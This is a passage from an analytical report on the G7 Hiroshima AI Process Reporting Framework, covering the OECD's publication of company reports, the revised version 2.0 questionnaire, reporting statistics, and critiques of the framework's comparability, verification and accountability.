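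Small and medium-sized firms were the main target of these changes. Canada had already published a toolkit for them under its 2025 presidency, which identified three of the Code's actions as especially hard to apply: assessing risks before introducing a system, monitoring for incidents afterwards, and taking part in technical standards. Questions about training data or the security of model weights are of little relevance to a small firm that buys an AI product, so the division by role should save it a good deal of work.

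Fixed answer options should make it easier to count how many organisations follow a practice and to compare organisations. But ticking a box takes less thought than describing a procedure and reveals less about how well the procedure works. The text fields can make up for this only if organisations use them fully. The new format also didn't add stronger checks. The OECD states on the current page that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the content of reports before publication.

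Wider participation also weakens the connection with the Code, which the G7 wrote for organisations developing the most advanced systems. The more than 50 organisations that pledged to use version 2.0 include Mistral AI, a French model developer, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and the online fashion retailer Zalando. Their reports may help other users of AI, but they reveal little about whether frontier developers test for the dangers that the Code lists. The OECD has also become more modest about the framework's role. Its 2025 press release said that the initiative "monitors the application" of the Code, while its May 2026 release said that the framework "contributes to monitoring" it.

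### The website, the list and the Code

The ministers had planned a single website with policy news and a list of organisations committed to the Code. Japan's communications ministry and the OECD now share that job. The ministry runs the Hiroshima AI Process website, which has the official texts and news of the Friends Group. The site's *Reporting Framework* page directs readers to the OECD for company reports. The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025.

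The OECD's list is stricter than the one the ministers promised in 2023. Their list would have required a company only to commit to the Code, but the OECD also requires it to complete the questionnaire. Inflection AI, an early supporter of the Code, is not on the OECD's list. The questionnaire requirement is an improvement because it gives outsiders specific statements to compare with the company's behaviour.

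The Code hasn't changed, although in December 2023 the G7 ministers intended to keep it "reviewed and updated as necessary" to suit a fast-moving technology. The Japanese ministry's guide of June 2026 still reproduces the eleven actions of 2023 and links to the original document. The G7 and the OECD have revised the questionnaire instead, which is easier because governments don't have to renegotiate the Code. As a result, companies may now report on how they manage AI agents, even though the Code has no specific guidance on agents.

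### How the G7 now describes the framework

Recent G7 declarations emphasize AI adoption more than accountability. The ministers met in Montréal on 8 and 9 December 2025. According to the UK government's *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2025), their commitments concerned AI for growth, quantum technologies, a resilient and competitive digital economy, and supply chain security. They also issued a separate statement on helping small and medium-sized firms adopt AI.

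In Paris on 29 May 2026, G7 ministers praised the revised Reporting Framework as a "key multi-stakeholder platform to advance coherence" among ways of assessing, reporting and reducing AI risks (G7, 2026). Coherence is useful, especially to companies that face similar questions from several governments. But in December 2023 the ministers' stated purpose was to help developers "stay accountable", and at Trento they aimed to learn whether the Code of Conduct works. The Paris declaration doesn't mention the Code, and its passage on the framework contains neither "monitoring" nor "accountability". As evidence of progress, the ministers cited "significantly broader private sector engagement", which shows how many companies report but not whether they follow the Code's recommendations.

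## What company reports show, and whether they make companies accountable

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports under the Reporting Framework, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Most of the leading American developers have filed at least one. The reports are a useful guide to what companies say about managing AI risks, and the new questionnaire makes their answers easier to count. They are much weaker evidence of what companies do, because the OECD doesn't check the answers and many are too general for anyone else to check.

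### Who has reported

Published totals differ because sources counted at different times. The first figure below comes from the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, the second from the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* and the third from Bogen and colleagues. The others come from the OECD's public list and announcements.

| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
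| Spring 2025 | 19 | First published reports |
| September 2025 | 20 | Reports in the OECD's first analysis |
| Late November 2025 | 24 | Reports in the study by Bogen and colleagues |
| End of 2025 | 25 | All reports published that year |
| May 2026 | More than 50 | Pledges to use version 2.0 |
| June to September 2026 | 31 | Reports submitted under version 2.0 |
| 30 November 2026 | 35 | The same 31, plus four published in November |

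OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years. Google reported in April 2025 and appears to have reported again in 2026. Amazon reported only in 2025, and the Canadian developer Cohere only in 2026. Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, are not on the list, and neither is any Chinese company.

According to *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), the absence of Meta and Mistral AI is striking because both helped to shape the framework. They were among 17 organisations that did so, and Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 had reported by late 2025.

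The list of pledges does not reliably show which organisations report. Only about 20 of the organisations that the OECD listed as pledging in May 2026 had filed under the new version by the end of November. Amazon and Mistral AI pledged but had not filed, while Anthropic filed but was not on the list. More may file, since the OECD will accept reports for its next analysis until 15 January 2027.

At least 15 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 reported again in 2026. Much of the growth in reporting came from France, which had no reports in 2025 and ten in 2026, the year of its G7 presidency. None of the ten French organisations is a leading model developer. Japan, which started the Hiroshima AI Process, had supplied nine of the first 24 reports. Recruiting by governments probably explains part of this pattern.

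### What organisations say they do

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises its analysis of the first 20 reports. Organisations identify risks in very different ways. Some assess effects on society as a whole, while others look at a single application. Many use red-teaming and AI tools to find faults. Developers of highly capable models describe capability thresholds like OpenAI's.

Companies that sell to consumers publish documents about their models and systems, while those that sell to businesses mostly disclose information in contracts, which outsiders rarely see. Organisations often worked with governments and universities but less with civil society.

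The analysis also covers provenance and labelling, which interest the G7. Most organisations tell users when AI is involved, usually through their policies or product design. Only larger firms were trying out watermarks, cryptographic signatures and similar tools, and few had adopted them widely.

The evidence supports only the claim that leading developers report taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure. When it released the analysis, the OECD (2025) went further and announced that they "are taking" such steps. The 20 organisations volunteered, so their practices are probably better documented than those of developers that did not take part.

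The tick-box answers in version 2.0 allow more precise findings. Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo introduced the new reports on 23 November 2026 in the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, the first of a series of posts. (They give 25 as the number of reports in the 2025 analysis, but that analysis covered 20.)

A second post, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, followed on 1 December. Of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September, 26 build or deploy AI agents, for uses including customer service, legal research and healthcare. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying agents' risks, and 16 describe how they deal with agents when managing risks over a system's lifetime.

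Only eight of the 26 describe assessing the whole system and not just the model. An AI agent's risks depend heavily on what it can access. A model's wrong answer in a chat window may do little harm, but the same model could send the wrong payment if it is connected to a company's bank account. A system-level assessment covers the agent's tools, data, memory and connections to other software. One very small firm reported checking each AI tool for "what it could do without human action".

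The gap between 20 and eight is probably the framework's most useful result, since it points to a specific weakness that governments and customers could ask about. However, the figures are based on companies' own descriptions. An organisation may assess the whole system without mentioning it, or describe an assessment it rarely carries out.

### How much a reader can learn

In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues, including researchers from the Washington-based Brookings Institution and Center for Democracy and Technology, studied the first round of reports. They read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed developers, deployers, civil society groups and people who had designed the framework. Researchers were the largest group of survey respondents, and about half of all respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

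The reports range from 9 to 60 pages. Microsoft's is the longest, while OpenAI's has 30 pages, Google's 28 and Anthropic's 10, according to the annex by Bogen and colleagues. Length is a poor measure of substance. The second-longest report, at 43 pages, is from TELUS Digital, a Canadian company that marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

Anthropic's 2025 report has a different problem, which is that few of its answers give much detail. The company refers readers to sections of its Transparency Hub, a website about its own practices, for how it classifies risks, tests models before release and protects their weights. Asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks, it answers only "yes". In one of the fuller answers, Anthropic explains that all new staff learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks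 as models improve.

About a third of the 24 reports linked extensively to outside pages. Those pages may contain everything a reader needs, so a short report doesn't prove that a company's safety work is weak. But a company can change its website at any time, and someone comparing its 2025 and 2026 reports may then be unable to find out what it claimed in 2025. Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations put the information in the report itself, even if they have to copy it from elsewhere.

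The study found that developers under intense public scrutiny may give less detail than others because they can cite the many policies they have already published. Telecoms operators and IT firms tended to describe their general risk management, including committees and legal reviews, and said little about dangers specific to frontier models.

Even careful reports were hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information on particular models, and one focused on models. A customer choosing between two suppliers might therefore find that one had described a model and the other a corporate policy. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or took another approach.

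The reports also contain few measurements. Companies described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most also did not clearly separate current practices from planned or experimental ones. Bogen and colleagues attribute part of this to the questions. A company asked whether it follows a practice can answer truthfully without revealing how well the practice works.

### Why companies take part, and why they object to scores

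Companies wrote for different readers, which helps explain why their reports are so uneven. In April and May 2025, Ema and colleagues interviewed representatives of 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations, mostly the people who had drafted the reports. Seven of the companies were Japanese and four were American, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. All 11 were large, so the interviews provide little evidence about smaller organisations.

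The interviewees had five audiences in mind: international bodies, national policymakers, business partners, the general public and their own staff. A report for engineers at a client company needs technical detail that would put off most consumers. Ema and colleagues therefore suggest that each organisation name its main audience at the start.

Many interviewees valued preparing the report because it made departments coordinate and agree on who was responsible for what. Bogen and colleagues also found that reporting can help a company spot gaps and bring scattered policies together. These internal improvements are the framework's best-supported benefit, although the evidence comes largely from participants. They may make companies safer without making them accountable to anyone outside.

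The sharpest disagreement arose in June 2025, at a Tokyo meeting of interviewees, officials and academics. Ema and colleagues presented criteria for evaluating the reports, with a sample ranking, and some participants strongly objected. The researchers came to share much of this concern and warned that companies might write to improve their scores, that crude rankings would ignore differences between industries, and that the prospect of a bad score could deter companies from reporting.

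These participants had an obvious interest in avoiding scores, but their objection has some merit. A ranking would embarrass a company that reported candidly and would not affect Meta. It could also reward polished writing, since the researchers would be scoring descriptions that nobody had verified.

Bogen and colleagues point out that a company with unusually strong practices has less reason to report if outsiders can't tell it apart from its competitors. They add that companies may resist making reports easier to compare because that would expose their weaknesses. Comparing answers to one specific question, such as whether a company assesses an agent's tools and connections, seems a reasonable compromise. Readers would learn more from this than from an overall score, and companies would find it harder to game with good prose.

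### The case for voluntary reports

Business groups hoped that the framework would spread good practice and bring national rules closer together. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) praised the common format, which it expected to make companies' measures easier to compare. It also argued that compatible rules help companies that work in several countries. The group issued the statement on 14 April 2025, before the OECD had announced the first reports, so it describes expectations rather than results.

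The evidence on duplicate paperwork is better. In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 of the questionnaire with the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, Ségerie and Salter report that 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU rules cover. Of those questions, 58% align strongly or partly with the rules, which is about 46% of the whole questionnaire.

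A company that has gathered evidence for EU regulators can reuse much of it in a report to the OECD. But that report doesn't fulfil any duty under EU law, so filing it is extra work. The company gains publicity, because the OECD publishes its answers in full, while the technical documentation that the AI Act requires goes to regulators.

Climate reporting offers some support for starting with voluntary disclosure. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies at first reported emissions and climate risks in inconsistent formats. A common framework followed in 2017, giving researchers and regulators comparable reports to build on, and governments later made parts of this reporting mandatory. By this reasoning, the Hiroshima questionnaire is useful even if it changes little at first, because it establishes the vocabulary for later rules.

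The same history also supports the critics. Saeri and colleagues cite research on the United Kingdom, where listed companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made reporting a legal duty. Emissions are also far easier to measure than the quality of a company's safety work, so AI reporting may have a smaller effect even if it becomes mandatory.

### Does version 2.0 answer the critics?

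Saeri and colleagues, most of them at the research group MIT FutureTech, call the Hiroshima framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". They want companies to state which AI risks they face and which measures address each one. The first version of the questionnaire mostly concerned methods, such as how an organisation defines and identifies risks, so a company could answer it by describing its procedures without listing the risks its own products pose.

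Their study suggests that this gap is real, although they examined companies' public documents, not the reports to the OECD. They looked at 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among the 100 largest, 32% did not acknowledge any AI risk. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample leaves out several leading developers that were not listed on a stock exchange.

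The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* deals with some complaints better than others.

| Criticism | What version 2.0 changed | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reports are hard to compare | Organisations select their roles and tick boxes on several questions | One organisation can select several roles, and written answers still vary |
| The audience is unclear | None of the main changes that the OECD lists concerns readers | Organisations may still write for very different people |
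| Reports contain few measurements | Organisations can name the tools and metrics they currently use | Naming a metric is not the same as giving a result |
| Companies can avoid naming their risks | The OECD now asks directly about risks from AI agents | The main published figures on agents count practices for finding risks, not the risks found |
| Nobody verifies the answers | No change | The OECD publishes reports without reviewing them |
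| Commitments have no law behind them | No change | A company can decline to report |

The improvements mainly affect the form of the reports. They are much more useful to a reader who already trusts the companies and wants to know which practices are common than to one who suspects a company of exaggerating.

Bogen and colleagues propose that each report state whether an outsider audited any part of it and, if so, who, when, and what they found. Ema and colleagues think audits may belong in a separate system, because the framework depends on companies' willingness to take part. The two positions are compatible, since an auditor could work independently of the OECD and the company could disclose the findings in its report.

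Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. This commitment is also voluntary, but it is stronger than reporting to the OECD because auditors with access to internal records could test claims that the OECD only publishes.

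CAIDP, which wants enforceable law, called the reports "a meaningful step toward greater public accountability" in June 2025. But it urged G7 leaders to ban AI systems that violate human rights and to require the termination of systems that escape human control. A questionnaire can't do either, because a company that admits to running such a system breaks no rule of the framework.

CAIDP has the stronger argument on accountability. To hold a company to account, people need to know what it has promised, find out whether it kept the promise, and impose some consequence if it didn't. When the answers are specific, the reports help people learn what a company has promised. But the framework relies on outsiders to uncover false statements, and the heaviest penalty the OECD can impose is removal from a web page.
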